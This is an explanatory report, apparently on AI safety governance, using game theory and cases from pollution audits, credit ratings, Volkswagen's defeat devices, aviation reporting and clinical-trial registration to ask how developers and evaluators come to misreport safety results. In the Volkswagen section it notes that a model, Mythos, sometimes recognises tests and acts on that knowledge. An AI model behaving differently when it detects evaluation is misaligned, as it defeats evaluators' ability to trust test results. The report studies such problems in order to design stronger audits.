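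The formula also assumes that nobody forgives. If customers forgive after four rounds, the developer can expect to lose at most 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gains, so it will hide the result however patient it is.

Even a high *d* makes honesty possible but not certain. By the folk theorem in game theory, patient players can also settle into many worse patterns, which last because everyone expects them to. If customers already assume that all developers hide bad results, an honest developer has no trust to lose, and *v* is close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that the players settle on the best pattern available, which is plausible for two parties who talk regularly but less so for a whole market.

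### Checking on a known timetable

The chance of discovery depends partly on whether the developer knows when checks will come. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds to an auditor that checks four of them. If the firm knows which four, it can report truthfully in those rounds and add five percentage points to the figure in the other eight, and the auditor will find no gap. In the model above, *q* is then zero, and misreporting benefits the firm more than honesty, however patient the firm is.

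A firm can no longer plan to be honest only in the audited rounds if the auditor picks those rounds at random and keeps them secret. If the firm exaggerates in eight of twelve rounds, it escapes detection only when all four audits fall in its four honest rounds, a chance of 1 in 495.

A firm can also hide an exaggeration by basing its report on fewer cases. With 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin of error is about three points, so a five-point gap stands out, but with 100 cases the margin is about ten points and the auditor can't tell the same gap from chance. Requiring a minimum sample size addresses this problem. Burnat and Davidson also test an auditor that checks every later round once it has found a gap, but a firm that knows the regular timetable never triggers the extra checks.

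The simulated firms follow fixed instructions and don't weigh gains against losses, and Burnat and Davidson did not fit the simulation's numbers to real companies. The simulation is therefore useful for finding loopholes in a checking rule, but it can't show how many companies use them.

Much AI testing is weakened because developers know when it will happen, which is just before a launch whose date they choose. Evaluators could fairly cheaply add surprise tests of models already on sale, using ordinary accounts that the developer wouldn't recognise. They can't do this with models that a company uses only internally.

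### The evaluator's own calculation

Suppose an evaluator discovers Heron's bad result. If it publishes, it gains *b*, which might be reputation, donations or the satisfaction of having done its job. With probability *r* the developer retaliates by ending its access, which is worth *a* in every later round. It publishes only if

*b* ≥ *r* · *da*/(1 − *d*).

With *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.3, *b* must be at least 2.7 when *d* is 0.9, but only 0.3 when *d* is 0.5, so an evaluator that expects to close next year risks little by being blunt.

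| *d* | Value of the future, in rounds | Developer's expected loss from hiding (*q* = 0.5, *v* = 1) | *b* needed for the evaluator to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.857 | 6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.968 | 30 | 15 | 9 |

The long relationship that disciplines the developer can therefore also silence the evaluator. That silence weakens the discipline on the developer, because the evaluator supplies much of *q*. Suppose *g* is 3, *b* is 2, and *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the evaluator keeps quiet. If *d* is below 0.857, the developer hides the result because it doesn't care enough about the future. If *d* is above 0.870, the evaluator values its access too much to publish, so the developer still hides the result unless *d* is at least 0.968. The evaluator keeps the developer honest only when *d* is between 0.857 and 0.870.

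Lowering *r* widens the band. Suppose half of what the evaluator could lose is access and half is fees from the developer. A law guaranteeing access might cut the chance of losing it from 0.3 to 0.03. The average risk, *r*, would then fall to 0.165, and at *d* = 0.9 the evaluator would need a *b* of about 1.5 instead of 2.7. Paying evaluators from a common fund could cut the risk of losing fees by the same amount. With both changes, *r* would be 0.03, the required *b* would fall to 0.27, and the upper end of the band would rise from 0.870 to 0.985.

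Neither measure would bring *r* to zero. A developer with a legal duty to give access can still answer questions slowly, and the fund's managers may have favourites.

The evaluator's reputation can also give it a reason to speak up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people later learn it kept quiet, and that it would then lose 1 per round. The *b* it needs at *d* = 0.9 falls from 2.7 to 0.9. People are more likely to find out when the evaluator can announce its review in advance, as METR could with Anthropic.

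### Why candour can raise the next demand

A developer with nothing shameful to hide may still prefer to reveal little, because what it reveals could lead to tougher demands later. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analysed this problem in centrally planned economies. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and its target is 100. If it makes 120, the planner will demand 120 next year, so it makes 100. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Fiocco and Strausz (2014) trace it to the regulator's inability to promise not to use what a firm reveals against it later.

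Suppose Heron's developer lets AISI read the model's raw reasoning and test it for 40 days. AISI now knows this is feasible and will reasonably ask for at least as much with Heron 2. If the openness earns the developer goodwill worth 2 today but adds 0.3 to its costs in every later round, the added costs total 2.7 at *d* = 0.9, so the developer would do better to offer 20 days and say it couldn't manage more. At *d* = 0.5 the added costs total only 0.3 and the developer would be open, so here too a more patient developer is less candid.

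AISI could promise to ask for no more than 40 days for the next three models. It couldn't responsibly promise to ignore a danger it discovered during that time, even though that may be the promise developers want most. Limits on testing time and paperwork are easier to offer and keep.

Information from competitors also helps. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* points out that competitors often know things about a firm that its regulator doesn't.

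If AISI based its requests on the average of what five developers provide, ten extra days from one developer would raise the standard for everyone by only two days. That developer would then have less to fear from being open. But the five companies could agree to offer very little.

### Capture, and a third party at the table

A regulator can avoid the ratchet by going easy on a company that cooperates. Outsiders may struggle to tell this leniency from capture, in which an overseer gradually acts more in the interests of those it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate, such as long acquaintance and wide discretion, also allow capture to develop. The usual remedies for capture, such as rotating staff and narrowing their discretion, make cooperation harder.

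*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from Scholz's example of sulphur pollution. Each cell in the example's table gives the sulphur removed and the firm's cost.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

In a single round, whatever the other does, the firm saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, each can begin by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. With these figures, cooperation can last if *d* is at least 0.5.

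Suppose the regulator comes to care about the firm's costs as well as the sulphur, and counts $1 million as equal to 25 tons. Once the firm's costs carry more than a third of the weight in the regulator's decisions, the regulator would rather leave an evading firm alone than get strict. The firm can then evade in every round without paying a bribe.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful because it stops the regulator from making new demands on a firm that has already complied. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". In Scholz's example, it also requires the regulator to give the firm's interests a weight of just over a third, so the regulator can't have the useful sympathy without the harmful kind. Ayres and Braithwaite hope professional disapproval can separate the two, if colleagues look down on both officials who bully cooperative firms and officials who let cheats go.

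Their main proposal, which they call tripartism, gives a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Most Australian states had recently adopted something similar for workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany inspectors, receive their reports and pursue a case that the inspector had dropped.

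A firm then has to win over more people. If capturing the regulator costs 2 and brings in 5, the firm gains 3. If it must also capture two groups for 2 each, it pays 6 in total and loses 1.

The firm can capture the group too, and a second group set up to watch the first could be captured in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the group's position must be contestable. Its members need to see what their leaders agreed to, and rival leaders or groups must be able to replace the current ones. The group also needs money for technical advice, since a legal right is of little use to people who can't understand the evidence.

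A group might instead be too zealous and punish firms that cooperate. Scholz found that American states with more labour involvement in workplace safety had less effective enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the study measured involvement by counting complaints, and that weak enforcement may cause workers to complain. They also argue that groups seek symbolic victories mainly when excluded from the real decisions. This is plausible, but in their 1991 article they describe their case as purely theoretical.

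No outside group has all three powers over AI developers. METR has seen a good deal of confidential information but can't prosecute anyone, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties under SB 53. Giving a group the right to sue would be fairly simple, but giving it full information is harder, because it can't show all its members the prompts that got a model to help with a weapon. A few members with security clearance could read them, but the rest would have to take their leaders' word, which weakens the protection against capture.

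### Users who check and users who stop

Other researchers have asked whether ordinary users and journalists could do some of this work. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better instead of calculating the best choice.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models interactions among users, developers and regulators. In the model, regulators receive funding when users adopt AI. If users adopt it whether or not regulators do their job, enforcement only adds to regulators' costs. Regulators therefore learn to neglect enforcement, however large the fines that developers would face.

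In the model, paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch works only for a while. As developers start to comply, regulators run out of offenders and stop looking, and unsafe development returns. It works better if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. If enforcement costs 0.5, a diligent regulator then nets 3.5 and a lazy one gets nothing. But if enforcement costs 5, the diligent regulator loses money and safe development fails.

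*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models one user and one developer interacting for ten rounds, without the regulator as a player. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users check every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. The developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its model, and safety costs it 0.5.

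A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round. Against a user who never checks, an unsafe developer earns 4 minus any penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 0.5 to deter it. A user who checks will leave after one bad round, so the unsafe developer's average over ten rounds is below 0.4. Users who check can keep developers safe even when the penalty is tiny. But when all developers are safe, checking is wasted effort, so users gradually stop, and an unsafe developer can profit again.

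In simulated runs with a penalty of only 0.1, the result depended on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, developers kept building AI safely. At a cost of 0.5, trust and unsafe development rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI requires penalties above the cost of safety, and checks with a low enough cost that users can make them at least occasionally. But their low-cost run suggests that checks can sometimes make up for a weak penalty.

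Few users can test Heron themselves, so they may rely on journalists. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can either investigate or guess. In its main examples, a guess is wrong half the time. If every user follows the commentators' advice, investigating is then worthwhile only when the reward for being right and the damage from being wrong together exceed twice the cost of investigating. When commentators report accurately on developers, developers build safe AI without formal regulation. When the rewards are too low, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

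Users may have to pay for good reporting. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), they pay more to follow an outlet that investigates than one that recommends products at random. Public access to test logs would make investigations cheaper. So would the right to query a model without its safeguards, though that right could rarely be given to the public.

Overlapping groups of researchers built the Alalawi, Bashir and Balabanova models, which share many assumptions. Their shared finding that it matters for checking to take few resources therefore has weaker support than three independent studies would provide. None of the models uses data on how real users or developers behave.

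### Where the models fit badly

In Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, 100 regulators copy whichever regulator does best. But Britain has only one AISI, and a hospital that wants a frontier model has only a handful of suppliers. If the hospital catches Heron's developer hiding a result, it may stay with that developer because the alternatives are worse or no more honest. The lost trust then barely reduces the developer's sales, so *v* is small. Evaluators are also scarce. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the audits. Ayres and Braithwaite's argument requires replacing captured evaluators, which is hard when there are so few.

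One advantage of having few parties is that everyone knows who cheated last time. A more realistic model would need to include this, along with funders, journalists and the fact that governments also buy AI. These additions soon make the equations too hard to solve, which is one reason Dave and colleagues used a simulation.

AI models also change quickly. Three rounds without a safety problem are some evidence about Heron, but Heron 2 may have new abilities and fail in new ways. A record of honest reporting should carry over better because it depends more on the company's habits than on the model, although the staff who formed those habits may leave. Frequent releases could discourage lying if a lie helped the developer only until the next model, because the developer would then be risking years of trust for a few months of sales.

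A developer may also believe that whoever builds the most capable system first will win nearly everything. To that developer, *g* is enormous and later rounds hardly count. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't fully capture this race.

These models fit worst when a harm may happen only once, because they all rely on users and regulators learning from bad rounds and punishing the developer in later ones. If skipping a precaution gives each release a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is still an 82% chance that nothing has gone wrong after 20 releases. In that case, users who judge by results would trust the developer as much as a careful one. After a catastrophe, there may be no later round in which to punish the developer. The penalty therefore has to be for skipping the precaution, which an inspector could discover in any of the 20 rounds.

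## What have other industries learned about checking the same firms year after year?

Game theory can explain why a checker might go easy on a firm it will check again. To find out how often this happens, someone has to measure the same thing independently and compare the results with the checker's report. Researchers have done this in a few older industries, most thoroughly for factories in western India.

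### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for false reports. But factories often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably making them up.

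Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. The other plants paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

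Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured some plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors' reports against independent readings.

| | Plant chooses and pays | Random assignment, pooled pay, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
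| Soot readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The auditors reported numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also made the effect look larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

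The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report on Heron would have less effect if nobody had the power to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They expected the changes to depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe. Gujarat introduced random assignment and set fees in 2015, but officials still hadn't introduced random on-site re-checks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The national audit rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but leave fees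 to later guidelines.

AI regulators could copy much of this. California's verifier law lets developers choose and pay their verifiers, and relies on safeguards much like those that failed in Gujarat. If one of three verifiers is lenient, a developer that can choose will find it, while random assignment gives only a one-in-three chance of getting it. Re-checking even a small share of tests is also effective. If an evaluator invents ten results and a second team repeats a random fifth of all tests, there is an 89% chance that it repeats at least one of the ten.

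Gujarat's measurements are harder to copy in AI evaluation. The auditors and re-checkers there used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was a sign of cheating. Two honest AI evaluators can get different scores if they use different model versions, prompts or settings.

### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds want high credit ratings because investors then accept lower interest. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. The gap between the two changes gave researchers a natural experiment.

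*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

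Higher ratings can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch. If issuers shared more information with agencies they were paying, that could explain both the higher ratings and the better predictions. So payment by the firm under review doesn't always ruin the review, at least for a fairly simple product.

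It did more damage with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts and divide the income into slices. The safest slice gets paid first and usually had the top rating, AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) compares one agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. On average, the AAA slice was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. For the fifth of deals that did worst in the model, the model supported an AAA slice of 42.6% of the deal, but the agency approved 69.4%. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades.

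The banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often tell how a deal would score before they submitted it. AI developers can do the same with a public benchmark. An issuer could also pay a small fee to keep a disappointing rating secret and then try another agency, much as a developer can withdraw a weak model variant from Arena.

Other evidence suggests that money is a cause. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) found that European issuers got better ratings from agencies they gave more business. The advantage was twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals, and most of it came in the boom of 2004 to 2006. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) found that even within one agency, the division that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them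 afterwards. The two had different financial incentives.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) showed in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that credit rating agencies facing competition inflated ratings beyond what their models supported. A larger market of AI evaluators could also produce inflated results if developers choose among them.

Punishment did not stop credit rating agencies from favoring their clients either. The two biggest agencies settled with the US government over their part in the financial crisis and promised to protect the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls, so a downgrade directly costs the agency's client money. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any given quarter was about 25% lower. This pattern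 stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, and the settlements did not weaken it.

A checker paid by customers wouldn't necessarily be neutral. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. Similarly, a hospital that has spent two years building its systems around Heron may not want to hear that Heron is unsafe.

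Researchers could expose inflated credit ratings because borrowers eventually repay or default. No equivalent event shows whether a favourable AI safety report was right, and a developer may withdraw the model before anyone finds out. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep its reputation longer than a lenient rating agency.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen deceived checkers who were doing their jobs, whereas in Gujarat and on Wall Street the checkers themselves were at fault. Nearly half a million diesel cars it sold in the United States had software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

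Carmakers had to test vehicles already in use, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its laboratory. Neither programme found Volkswagen's defeat devices, as Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. More laboratory tests of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. The EPA had been catching manufacturers using such devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, so it knew this kind of cheating was possible.

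The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean. It hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, showed that a diesel could meet the standard.

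*Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success* (Ewing, 2016) reports that the team had only $70,000 for the work. Volkswagen agreed in June 2016 to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion. A month later, the director of the university's emissions centre was still worried about how to pay his staff. Checkers can greatly benefit the public while gaining almost nothing themselves, which is a good argument for public funding.

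The researchers also needed help from regulators with power over Volkswagen. A timeline by the university centre, CAFEE (2019), dates the tests to spring 2013 and the final report to May 2014. In December 2014, Volkswagen blamed a software problem and offered a recall. It admitted the deception only on 3 September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Carmakers, unlike American AI developers, need approval for each year's models, so the regulators could withhold it until Volkswagen gave an honest answer about its earlier cars.

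AI evaluators face a similar problem, because Anthropic has found that Mythos sometimes recognises a test and acts on that knowledge. But unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to detect tests, a model can learn to recognise them during training without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no incriminating emails. The remedy is still to test the product in conditions that resemble ordinary use. The ICCT says that governments in Europe, China, India, South Korea and the United States now test emissions on the road, and EU countries must carry out a minimum number of independent tests each year.

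Evaluators can test public AI models without warning through ordinary accounts, which comes close to testing a car on the road, but they can't easily recreate settings such as a hospital's records system.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

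The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards, and publishes warnings and a searchable database.

The protection has limits. The FAA may not use a report to take action against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting within ten days, unless the violation involved incompetence or the FAA has found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate the event using other evidence and put the violation on the pilot's record, even when it waives the penalty.

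Pilots clearly trust NASA's reporting scheme, since they and others have sent it more than two million reports. It is harder to prove that the scheme has saved lives. Airline accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also introduced better engines, training and ground-proximity alarms over that time, and no comparable group of airlines went without the scheme. The reports also can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose which events to report.

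For AI, the most useful feature is that reports go to a body separate from the enforcer. The White House's task force lacks this separation because the head of the FTC co-chairs it. An office without enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses from every developer and give the others the kind of warning that TWA never got.

The waiver of penalties fits AI less well. It protects individual pilots, who could die in a crash if they ignore a hazard. A developer's executives don't face that risk, and a company could use the waiver to avoid penalties for its violations. AI regulators could give individual engineers the full waiver but only reduce fines for companies that report promptly.

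### Registering clinical trials

A drug company that runs ten trials and publishes only the three that worked is reporting selectively, as Heron's developer did with its five benchmark scores. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured the effect of selective publication for 12 antidepressants. Companies had to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about trials in advance if they wanted to use them to win approval, so the agency's files gave Turner's team a nearly complete list of the trials, 74 in all.

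| The FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. The regulator had information that the doctors lacked. Hospitals are in the same position as those doctors when governments test AI models and don't share the results.

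Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers didn't publicly register before enrolling the first patient. The registration must state the main outcome, so that researchers can't measure twenty things and later present the one that improved as the purpose of the study. A 2007 US law also requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing.

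In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal, only 8% did. We would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data. But other things also changed around 2000, and improving on existing treatments may have become harder.

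Some researchers have also departed from their own registrations. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found that 31% of 147 properly registered trials had published a different main outcome from the one they registered. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that the American law covered. They found that 41% had posted results on time and 36% had posted none. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any.

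Registration has therefore probably reduced selective reporting, but it is far from ending it. Its most certain benefit is that outsiders can count the missing results and name those responsible, which nobody could do from the journals alone.

Suppose Heron's developer had to register the security benchmark, the model version, the settings and the number of runs before testing began. If it then published one score instead of five, readers would know that four were missing. The developer couldn't sensibly register every test it runs during training, but it could register those it will use to justify a release.

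However, an AI company can cheat a registry more easily than a drug company can. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients, so it is hard to run one in secret. A developer can test Heron privately in an afternoon and register the test the next morning, once it knows the result. Registration would work much better if an outsider held the test questions, because the outsider would know how many times the developer had run the test.

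### Which features have the best support?

The table ranks five design features by the strength of the evidence that they make reports more honest.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm doesn't pay the checker directly | Gujarat experiment; S&P's switch in 1974; CDO ratings | Issuer-paid ratings may have predicted defaults better |
| 2 | The firm doesn't choose the checker | Gujarat experiment; issuers' shopping for ratings | Nobody has tested it separately |
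| 3 | Someone re-checks a random sample | Gujarat experiment; Volkswagen, for tests in ordinary use | Only weak evidence of its separate effect |
| 4 | The firm registers tests before it knows the results | Comparisons before and after registration; counts of missing results | Other changes may explain the improvement; many firms ignore the rules |
| 5 | The law protects people who report mistakes | About 50 years of heavy use in aviation | No comparison group |

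The first three rank close together because they all rely mainly on one experiment. Separate payment comes first because evidence from the bond market also supports it. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that re-checks have a separate effect. Auditors who had recently had a re-check at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other plants under those rules. Rewarding accurate work also deserves a trial because reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, though the researchers did not randomise that change.

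A feature with a low rank has weak evidence behind it but may still be valuable. Protected reporting costs little and can reveal near misses that no auditor would see. A government could reasonably adopt protected reporting now and wait for better evidence before making registration compulsory for hundreds of AI tests.

### Where AI is different

AI models change much faster than factories or cars. More than two years passed between West Virginia's road tests and Volkswagen's confession, and the same cars were still on the road. In that time, Heron's developer might release several new models and retire the one in question. Re-checks of AI would have to happen within weeks, and developers would need to keep old versions available so a second team could repeat a disputed test.

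Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms to match at random. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and few organisations can test one properly. If there are three qualified evaluators, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same one next year and will soon know all three well. Random assignment would still stop it from picking a favourite, but each evaluator would have reason to stay on good terms with every developer. That makes paying evaluators from a shared pool and guaranteeing them access more important in AI than they were in Gujarat.

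People also disagree about what AI tests should measure. Indian law set a limit of 150 milligrams of soot per cubic metre, so a reading of 200 was over the limit whoever took it. No comparable number exists for how much help a model may give a novice with a dangerous experiment. A second team that repeated the evaluator's test could catch an invented score for Heron, but if the evaluator had honestly run a test that was far too easy, the second team would get the same result.
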